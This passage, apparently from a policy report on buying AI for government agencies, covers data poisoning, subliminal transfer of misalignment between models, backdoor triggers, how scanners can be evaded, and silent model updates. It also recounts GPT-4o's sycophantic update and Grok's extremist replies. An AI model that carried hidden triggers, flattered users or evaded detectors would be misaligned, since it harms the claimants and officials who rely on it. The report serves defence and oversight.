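Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student. In this test, the researchers used a GPT-4.1 teacher that they had fine-tuned on insecure code. Such training tends to make models give hostile or dangerous answers on other subjects. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists. About 10 per cent of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, and some called for violence. The misalignment rate was roughly ten times that of the comparison models.

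The transfer worked only when teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Training a trait into the teacher shifts its weights slightly. If a student starts from the same weights, training it to imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, shifts its weights in a similar direction. The theorem doesn't apply if the student starts from different weights.

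For the firm that fine-tuned Qwen on another company's summaries, the risk of hidden transfer depends on whether that company's model was also built on Qwen. If it was, the summaries might pass on its model's tendencies even if someone had read all 100,000 of them. If the other model has no connection with Qwen, a hidden transfer is unlikely, although the summaries can still teach visible bad habits. A buyer would need to know both models' origins to tell which case applies.

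Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to LoRA, a low-cost kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. In its experiments, the transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also generally disappeared when the student's standing instructions in testing differed from those in training. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a transfer when all the weights were trained, but in most of those runs it faded as training continued. The original study tested simple traits and, according to Nature Asia, says the mechanism needs more research. An attacker would struggle to rely on so fragile an effect, but a company that uses low-cost fine-tuning could still pick up a trait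 by accident.

### When clean data strengthens poison

Clarke and colleagues found that mixing clean data into poisoned training data can make the poison more effective. They told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 number lists for a user named Michael. No list contained a German word. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and everyone else in English.

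Longer training does not explain the result. Another student trained for just as many steps on only the poisoned lists never answered in German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 per cent German answers.

They suggest an explanation based on a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the student cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training favours the change that alters the model least, and this links German to the number task, which ordinary conversations don't involve. The clean lists have the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. In the statistical model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

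L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + qn))

In this formula, m is the number of poisoned examples and n is the number of clean ones. The value q measures how closely the clean data matches the poisoned data, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same task without the trigger). The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data leaves L at about 0.03, because q is 0.

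The experiments mostly fit this pattern. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general question-and-answer data, the German answers disappeared. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. With 500 poisoned images in its training set, it misread 9.8 per cent of marked test images. When the training set also included 9,000 matching clean images, it misread 60.5 per cent.

Souly and colleagues had found that extra clean data made little difference. The two results are compatible because their poison worked on its own, while Clarke and colleagues studied poison too weak to work alone. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and poison they had made themselves, and they did not test poison in a model's original training. Even so, their result shows a weakness in an obvious safety check. A contractor might train a trial model on a purchased dataset, find nothing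 wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the dataset with its own similar records.

Inspecting training data also has limits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a test of two automatic screens on sets of false statements, some of which made a model misaligned. The statements did not look harmful, and the screens flagged at most 2.25 per cent of the samples in any set, compared with 76 to 99 per cent of openly bad medical and financial advice. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic similarly concluded in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

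### Why acceptance tests miss rare triggers

An agency usually tries a system on sample work before accepting it. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a test of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once (1 − 0.999999^10,000). The agency would need to test about three million prompts to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

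Even when the trigger comes up, someone has to notice that the answer is wrong. If reviewers catch the bad answer half the time, the chance of detection falls to about 0.5 per cent.

Random testing also finds a trigger only if it turns up by chance. An attacker would choose one that almost never appears in normal work and supply it on purpose. Applicants and their doctors write much of what the claims assistant reads, so an attacker could put the trigger in a form without access to the agency's systems. The agency could test the model on every claim from last year and still learn little about how the model would handle that form.

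Microsoft found that incomplete or slightly wrong versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor as well, which makes it a little easier for testers to find. If such near misses were 50 times as common as the exact phrase, the chance of meeting one in 10,000 tests would rise from 1 per cent to about 39 per cent. However, attackers can train against this, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that they may deliberately suppress a backdoor's response to near misses.

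Acceptance tests are still worth running, because they catch common faults such as the missing medical conditions.

### What a signature proves

File checks work well against some kinds of tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one weight in a 140-gigabyte model changes the hash. A contractor can therefore detect changes by comparing the hash of its download with the one the developer published.

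An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the file and its published hash. A digital signature lets the contractor detect this. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the attacker cannot produce a valid signature for a different file. The contractor has to get the public key from a source it trusts, or it may check the attacker's file against the attacker's key.

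Now suppose that poisoned web pages got into the developer's training data and produced a backdoor the developer doesn't know about. The developer finishes the model, calculates the hash and signs it. The contractor behind the claims assistant downloads the file, and both the hash and the signature match. The signature proves that the file came from whoever holds the developer's key and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor that was already in the file when it was signed.

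If the agency later finds the backdoor, the developer's signature narrows the search for its source. Investigators can rule out the download site and look at the developer's data, staff and training systems. Other customers can compare hashes to see whether they have the same file. If the contractor fine-tuned the model, its version has a new hash that the developer never signed, so the contractor has to sign that version and record which original it used.

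An AI bill of materials lists a product's components, which can include the base model, the datasets, the libraries and their versions. When someone discovers a poisoned dataset or a compromised library, an agency with good lists can quickly find the systems that use it. But the supplier writes the list, so it can be wrong. It also has the same gaps as the supplier's training-data disclosure, and an entry such as "web data, 15 trillion tokens" will not help an agency identify 250 poisoned pages.

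Of these measures, safe file formats may give the most protection for the effort. A format such as safetensors stores the weights as plain numbers with a short description, and cannot hold code that runs when the file is loaded. A contractor can require such formats, scan all other files for malware, and open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine. These steps do not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because it is also stored as plain numbers.

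These checks also require the model file, which an agency using a hosted model never receives. The agency therefore has to ask the contractor or cloud company what they checked. It could also require them to record the hash of the model they load and report any change.

### How well backdoor scanners work

Scanners look for backdoors in a model's weights. Microsoft's scanner uses the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned training examples especially well. It prompts the model to repeat memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and checks whether any of them affect the model the way a trigger would. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable.

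Other detectors look for unusual patterns in a model's weights without running it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that tries to recover part of the trigger. The TrojAI programme developed detectors of both kinds and ran competitions on models with known backdoors. The table gives measured results. Its figures for Microsoft's scanner are as reported in *Compositional Threat Analysis*.

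| Detector | Result in the main test | Result on harder backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors gave a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models | Rebuilt a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models that wrote varied insecure code |
| The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14 cases | 0 of 16 when the attacker had planned for the detector |
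| The top four TrojAI detectors for one set of language models | Separated poisoned from clean models perfectly | At worst, about as good as guessing on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably |

The main-test results are good, but they come from backdoors that researchers planted in fairly small models. Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion weights, and Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion weights among the gaps in TrojAI's work. The results on harder backdoors matter more to an agency, because a capable attacker can read the published research and design a backdoor to evade the methods it describes.

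Another group tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on its own backdoor, which had no fixed trigger phrase and responded to an obsessive way of writing about fiction such as Harry Potter. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. The test used plain sampling rather than the full scanner, so it is evidence about one step of the method.

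False alarms also need more study. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 per cent of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. If backdoors are rare, most alarms could be false even at a 1 per cent rate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have a backdoor. A scanner with Microsoft's detection rate would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 100 clean models, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. Clean models can also learn accidental shortcuts that look like backdoors, and Reese and colleagues found that these often set off false alarms.

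When a scanner finds a problem, the agency should replace the model if it can. Reese and colleagues concluded that repairs can reduce the threat but cannot guarantee a clean model. In an Anthropic experiment that they describe, backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and one kind sometimes taught the model to recognise the backdoor's trigger more precisely.

Detecting a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger in advance. Linear probes are simple detectors that read a model's internal calculations as it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in controlled tests on backdoored models, probes distinguished imminent bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly, in some cases without any information about the trigger. That result may not hold for a backdoor made by a real attacker. Like the scanners, probes need access to the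 model's internals, so only the developer or host of a closed commercial model could use them.

### Whether anyone has done this to a government model

As far as the published record shows, all these backdoors came from researchers, and a sceptic could argue that agencies have more urgent security problems. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild". The programme had tried its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. There appears to be no public report since then of a poisoned model in a US government system.

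Recent warnings mostly concern risks other than hidden faults or tampering in models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported that former officials and security experts see ageing systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI as possible ways into government networks (*Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*). An accidental breach could be serious, but it would not be evidence that anyone had planted a backdoor in a model.

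The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. A successful backdoor produces few visible failures, and an officer who saw one would probably put it down to an ordinary model error. Most agencies cannot scan the models they use, and scanners do badly against attackers who plan for them. An intelligence agency that found a poisoned model might also keep the discovery secret. The lack of known cases is better evidence against frequent, clumsy attacks, since some of those would probably have come to light.

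Attackers may also have little need for backdoors now, because stealing a password or hiding instructions in an email takes less preparation than poisoning a model and hoping the target agency adopts it.

Reese and colleagues report that people have already found malicious model files, which run an attacker's code, in a public repository. A contractor should therefore deal with unsafe files and libraries first, especially since the checks require few resources. An agency can reduce the harm from backdoors without having to find them. It can prevent the claims assistant from approving payments or running programs, and have officers read a random sample of claim files in full. It could also run some claims through a second model from an unrelated developer and investigate large disagreements, since the two models are unlikely to share a trigger.

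## Model updates the agency does not control

When a model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier can alter the service at any time. An agency can test and accept a model, then later find that its staff are using something different, and the earlier test results may no longer hold. A silent change is a change to a running AI service that takes effect before anyone tells the customer.

Most silent changes probably have ordinary causes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies change their software and chips to improve performance, and modify models to block new jailbreaks. Some may also switch to cheaper versions. The customer sees the same product name throughout.

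### What can change behind one name

The table lists the parts of the claims assistant that could change while the name on the officer's screen stays the same. The last column covers an ordinary promise to keep the same model release, though a contract can include further commitments.

| What changes | Example | Does fixing the model release prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer trains the model further, and it becomes more agreeable | Yes, if the supplier keeps its promise |
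| System prompt | The contractor shortens its standing instructions, and summaries lose detail | No |
| Routing between models | Software starts sending short files to a smaller model | Only if the promise covers every request |
| Safety filters | A filter starts blocking medical records that mention a suicide attempt | No |
| Numerical precision | The host stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed but rounds the numbers | Not necessarily |
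| Serving software | New code for choosing tokens has a fault | No |
| Retirement date | The supplier brings forward the day it will switch the model off | No |

Different companies can control a model and the platform it runs on. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, it said the models there have safeguards at both levels. A change at either level could alter what users get.

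### Pinned versions and moving names

A pinned version is a fixed release of a model that customers can keep using until the supplier retires it. Its name often includes a date or version number, as in "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". A moving name refers to whichever version the supplier currently offers under that name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT within about a year, during which users saw the same name, "GPT-4o".

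Pinning works fairly well when the supplier takes care to keep the pinned version unchanged. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were among OpenAI's 19 services, which they watched for a combined 6.9 years. Thirty-four of the 37 involved open-weight models. A company that hosts an open-weight model can change the precision, software or chips it uses to run the model, even though the published weights stay the same.

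A version number in a model's name does not guarantee that the model stays the same. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected a change in a service called Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The host, Together AI, had redirected the name to a different model with twice as many weights. The company recorded the switch in its public changelog, but a customer who missed that entry would have kept requesting the old model and getting answers from the new one. An error message in response to requests for the old model would have been safer, because somebody would have noticed it.

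A pinned version also ends eventually. The agency then has to move to another model, perhaps on a date that suits only the supplier. (A government ban can force an even quicker move.)

### Three failures in 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a sycophantic one that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several improvements had combined badly. One rewarded the model for answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people often like being agreed with.

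OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It didn't announce the update because it expected users to notice little difference. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the earlier version. A claims officer using such a model might have received summaries that supported whatever the officer already thought.

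An update to software outside the model caused xAI's chatbot Grok to fail in July 2025. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI changed the software that supplied instructions to the Grok account on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update brought back old instructions, including one to reply to posts "just like a human". Grok began repeating the extremist views of users it was answering, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Staff saw the bad replies the next morning and removed instructions one at a time to find the cause. The update was live for 16 hours.

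xAI said that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a different change. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had told Grok in its published instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Czopek thought that training probably contributed too. But both accounts put a change of instructions shortly before the failure, and pinning the weights would not have stopped that.

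Six days after the failure, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received awards with the same ceiling that day (CDAO, 2025). The faulty update affected a public account on X, and nothing suggests that it reached a military system. Still, a buyer who had tested Grok's weights in June would have learned little about how the chatbot would behave on 8 July.

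Anthropic's failures that summer came from changes that it didn't know were harming answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in how it ran Claude:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer documents. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load, and in the worst hour two days later the share reached 16 per cent.
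- From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable. Thai characters could appear in the middle of an English answer.
- In late August, engineers rewrote the code that chooses tokens and removed an old workaround. The workaround had been hiding a fault in other software, which could now drop the most probable token from consideration. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

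Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation late in the month. Its own tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing fault began and five days after the main fix, Willison (2025) quoted the company's dates for the fault in *Anthropic status*. The full explanation followed on 17 September, according to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

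Two agencies using the same version of Claude could have been affected very differently that summer, depending on which cloud service they used. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud marketplace but stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's. A contract requiring notice of changes would not have helped either agency much, because Anthropic could not give notice of faults it had not found. OpenAI could have announced its update, but it thought the change was too small to mention.

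No public account appears to describe a silent change disrupting a federal agency's work in 2026. The nearest case involved GPT-5.6, which OpenAI announced openly. Kelley reported that it became available to government users weeks after one of the GPT-5.6 models had been involved in an autonomous digital attack. Agencies knew they were getting a new model and could decide whether to use it. Silent changes may have affected agencies unnoticed, because few agencies are likely to run checks that would reveal them.

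### How outsiders detect a change

The best-known early study is Chen, Zaharia and Zou's 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions. According to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 study found that the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted considerably over several months. It is evidence that updates matter, but not that suppliers conceal them, because it compared releases that OpenAI had openly labelled as different.

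The simplest way to check whether a model has changed is to ask it the same questions regularly and count the correct answers. This measures something the agency cares about, but it can be expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A model can also change substantially and still get the same number of questions right.

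Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the wording of answers instead. Suppose a tester collects 10 answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted copy of a model, and does the same with the service under test. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The difference between the two sets is then

D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

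Here S(A, A) is the average similarity between answers from the trusted copy, S(B, B) is the average similarity between answers from the service, and S(A, B) is the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same model, all three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. To judge whether D is too large to be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the sets many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the models differ.

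The test detected altered models 77.4 per cent of the time in the median case, with 10 answers per prompt and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. It was much worse at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit precision. Testers of commercial services often have to compare characters instead of tokens. When Gao and colleagues did this, they detected a swap between the large and small versions of Llama 3.1 about 75 per cent of the time.

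Researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that did not match the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A mismatch does not mean the service is worse, because differences in wording correlated only moderately with accuracy on a coding test. A pass is not conclusive either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the same test on resellers of model access, warns that it covers only the prompts the tester tried.

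A closed model has no trusted public copy to compare it with, so the agency or its contractor can save the model's answers when accepting it and compare later answers with them.

Newer methods are far cheaper because they use the probabilities behind a single token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages 10 readings from before a possible change and 10 from after. It then averages the gap between the two sets across all the candidates and shuffles the readings to test whether that gap could be due to chance. Even a single step of further training usually changes enough weights to shift these probabilities.

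Only 23 per cent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log probabilities. A 2026 method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues can detect changes to a model from its ordinary output alone. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. The tester sets the model to choose the most likely token every time, and tiny variations in the calculation make it sometimes give one token and sometimes the other. After even a small change to the model, it usually gives the same token every time.

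Three requests per check are not enough with a single border input. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model will return the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. With five border inputs, this will happen on all five in about one check in 1,000, so the researchers used five and averaged the results.

The table compares methods for detecting small, deliberate changes to open-weight models. The score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Costs assume hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

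| Method | What the tester must be able to see | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Answers | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities | Probabilities of tokens | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | First token of the answer | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The first three results come from tests on five models and the last from tests on a different set of nine, so small gaps between the scores mean little. In the second set of tests, a tuned version of Model Equality Testing scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The different sets of models can't explain the cost differences, which are much larger and make hourly checks affordable for any contractor.

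These methods also find changes in commercial services. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used border inputs to track 53 services over 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Leshin and colleagues built a monitor that makes 800 very short requests per check and compares the meaning of the answers. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, a new version, new serving software and lower precision at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a slight change in how randomly the model chose its words. In December 2025, the monitor flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed it had moved the model to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

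Customers cannot tell from an alarm what has changed or whether it matters, and suppliers may not explain. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, two refused to give details and two did not reply. A supplier that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test prompts and answer them from a stored copy, although customers might detect this by varying their prompts.

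### The numbers for the claims assistant

The contractor has the account with the cloud company, so it can run quick checks directly on the model. Those checks would miss a change in the contractor's own instructions or in the tool that scans the forms. To catch such changes, the agency needs to run complete claim files through the platform, as an officer would.

Suppose the assistant's suggested decision is right on 95 per cent of claims, and a new version is right on 92 per cent. The agency wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If it tests each version on a separate sample, the number of claims it needs per version is

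n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.03² ≈ 1,060

The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much each version's results vary by chance, and 0.03 is the fall in accuracy. Because the formula squares the fall, detecting a fall half as large would take roughly four times as many claims.

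The agency can often use fewer claims if it runs the same ones through both versions. Only claims that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. If the new version repeats all the old mistakes and adds some of its own, about 260 claims are enough. If it makes new mistakes on 4 per cent of claims and corrects old ones on 1 per cent, the agency needs about 430. If the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, it again needs about 1,060.

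Relying on live work is much slower. If officers check 20 claims a day in full, they will need 53 working days to reach 1,060 claims, and the old version's results must already be on file. Anthropic's routing fault lasted less time than that. Early on, the fault affected 0.8 per cent of requests. At that rate, the agency would have needed nearly 14,000 claims per version to detect it, even if every misrouted claim had come out wrong.

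A test aimed at a particular fault needs far fewer files. If the old version omits second medical conditions in 2 per cent of relevant files and the new one in 20 per cent, about 50 such files per version should reveal the difference. But somebody has to think of the fault first. OpenAI's testers, for example, had no launch test for sycophancy.

An update can also change many suggestions without changing average accuracy. Suppose the assistant can only suggest approving or refusing a claim, and the old and new versions are each right on 95 per cent of claims. If they make their mistakes on different claims, they disagree on 10 per cent. At an agency that handles 100,000 claims a year, the suggestion on 10,000 of them could depend on whether the assistant processed the claim before or after the update. The agency should therefore count disagreements between versions as well as errors. It should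 first run the old version twice on the same claims to measure how often its suggestions change without an update.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 46 per cent of years. Hourly tests at the same rate would produce about 438 a year, which is why Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues set a much stricter threshold for their live monitoring. It would be sensible for the contractor to run the cheap hourly check with a strict threshold, and for the agency to test the platform on its claim files whenever that check raises an alarm. The agency should also run the claim files on a schedule, because the hourly check does not cover the whole platform.

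### The danger of late updates and the Pentagon's 30-day direction

An agency could avoid many of these problems by freezing its model, but it would then keep the old version's faults. If OpenAI's customers had insisted on 30 days' notice of every change, they would have kept the sycophantic GPT-4o for another month. Anthropic fixed its routing fault on its main servers on 4 September 2025, but was still rolling out the fix on Amazon's marketplace when it published its explanation about two weeks later. Developers also update models to stop new jailbreaks, which attackers can read about and try on agencies that have not updated.

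The Pentagon has decided that delay in adopting new models is the greater danger. The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He directed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to agree a schedule with suppliers so that the newest models can be "deployed within 30 days of public release". He also made deployment within that time a primary criterion for future model purchases.

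GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported that the newest models must reach troops within 30 days. That is a little stronger than Hegseth's wording. He told the CDAO to make such speed possible but did not order every unit to switch by a deadline.

So far the Pentagon has been slower than that. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro arrived on GenAI.mil in April 2026, eight weeks after commercial customers got it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Google's head of public-sector business presented this as fast, and by the standards of government software it probably was. Pentagon leaders had promised Grok for "early 2026", according to an article carried by JTNC, the military's tactical networking centre. It joined the platform at the end of August, along with ChatGPT, according to Lopez's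 *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

The military's version of ChatGPT started with GPT-5.4 Terra. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that GPT-5.6 Terra, the company's latest model, would follow soon. Other agencies had been able to use GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise since early August. These few cases do not show what caused the delays, which could include security approval, contract talks or the vendors' own schedules.

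Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is partly persuasive, because a newer model may summarise intelligence better or resist an attack that works on the old one, and an opponent gains if the Pentagon waits a year for paperwork. But Hegseth applied the principle to the whole department, and the balance of risks depends on the task. A clerk can spot and redo a badly completed travel form, but there may be no time to correct a faulty summary of a possible target.

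The memorandum also lists authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate when they inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding. Those steps are the most likely to catch a bad update. GenAI.mil gained 500,000 users in its first week, so one faulty version could reach a very large workforce at once. That first launch, in December 2025, was hasty, according to earlier reporting cited by Fortune (2026). Hegseth made quick access to new models a buying criterion but did not require vendors to keep the previous version available.

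Thirty days can be enough for a proper check if the agency prepares. Suppose the benefits agency keeps a set of 1,060 old claims for which experienced officers have agreed the right decision. When a new version comes out, the contractor can run the claims through both the old and new versions, probably within a day. If both versions are 95 per cent accurate, they will disagree on at most 106 claims. Officers who review 20 files a day will finish in just over a week. The agency can then move a tenth of new claims to the new version, watch for complaints, and keep the old version ready in case it has to switch back.

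An urgent security fix should not wait for these steps. The contractor can install it immediately, tell the agency the same day, and run the 1,060 claims through the new version afterwards. FedRAMP's rules on significant changes and the notice periods in GSA's AI clause affect how quickly a supplier may act. Whatever the rules, the agency needs a saved set of the old version's answers, because the supplier may withdraw that version before anyone compares the two.

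## Platforms that contractors run for agencies, and what their security approval covers

The contractor behind the claims assistant might test a new model version in a few weeks, but it also has to keep the security approval for its whole platform valid. That approval consists of two decisions. FedRAMP assesses a cloud service once for all agencies and has called its decision a certification since 2026. An agency official then signs an authorization to operate, accepting the risk of using the service for that agency's work. FedRAMP used to call its decision an "authorization" too, so a manager could easily mistake a general review of a product for permission to use it on disability claims.

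### How a cloud AI service gets approved

The contractor starts by deciding which components the security authorization will cover, and documents its reasons. These components make up the authorization boundary. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the boundary must include everything likely to handle federal customer data or to affect its confidentiality, integrity (protection from improper changes) or availability (whether staff can reach it when they need it). For the claims assistant, the boundary would include the pages officers log in to, the scanning tool, the stored claim files and the computers that run the model.

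Many components of these platforms run on machines rented from a cloud company. A control is a single safeguard, such as a lock on the server room or a procedure for closing the accounts of people who leave. The contractor cannot guard the cloud company's building, so it inherits that control, which means it relies on the cloud company's own approval as evidence. The two companies share other controls. For example, the cloud company may patch the operating system while the contractor patches the software it installed on top. The agency decides which officers get accounts. Inheriting controls saves a lot of repeated work, but a weakness at the cloud company becomes the contractor's weakness. When controls are shared, a patch can be missed if each company thinks the other is responsible for it.

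The contractor then hires an outside assessor. FedRAMP tells assessors to check whether the provider did what it documented and whether the safeguards work as intended. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires them to examine the safeguards themselves, including the code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots.

Under the rules for agencies that FedRAMP (2026) published in June, the benefits agency must complete its own authorization before using the platform, even if FedRAMP has certified it. The agency must also read the provider's guide to secure settings and configure the service accordingly. For continuous monitoring, the provider then issues regular security reports, and officials can question it at quarterly reviews. Agencies "should" read the reports and consider the outside services a provider uses, but FedRAMP does not require them to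 do either.

Under an older route, an agency assesses and authorizes the product it wants, and FedRAMP reviews the file afterwards. The agency can use the product during the review, however long it takes.

### The 20x redesign and the priority route for AI

FedRAMP announced a redesign called 20x in March 2025. Under 20x, companies supply measurements of their security instead of written descriptions. The measurements cover a set of Key Security Indicators, which are meant to show whether safeguards work. After a pilot, FedRAMP opened 20x to cloud companies generally in June 2026, when it launched a single set of rules for the whole programme (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). Certifications now come in four classes. Class A is an entry level, and Classes B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels.

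The AI search company Perplexity received the first full Class C certification under the new rules, Will (2026) reported on 3 November in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. Seven services had Class A by then. ChatGPT held a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government held a Class B one. Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic.

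AI services could join the pilot through a priority route, which FedRAMP (2025) opened in August 2025 to chatbots for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service had to:

- offer features that large organisations expect, such as single sign-on and different levels of access for different staff;
- keep each customer's data separate, and not let anything a model learned from that data leave without the customer's permission;
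- show demand from at least five large agencies, or get a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers;
- be available through GSA's main purchasing schedule;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. None of the conditions concerns how accurate the answers are or how easily an attacker could hijack the model. The condition about demand is reasonable for a small office that cannot review every company at once, but it gives the fastest approvals to companies that agencies already know.

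A second round of the pilot, open to these AI services and a few other groups, ran from November 2025 to March 2026. FedRAMP counted 14 qualifying submissions and granted the first approvals on 6 March (FedRAMP, 2026).

### Changes that need notice and changes that need approval

FedRAMP used to have providers submit requests for significant changes. For most of these changes, providers now only have to notify their customers. The table lists the four types of change in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026).

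| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Regular patches, or normal improvements to the code | No notice |
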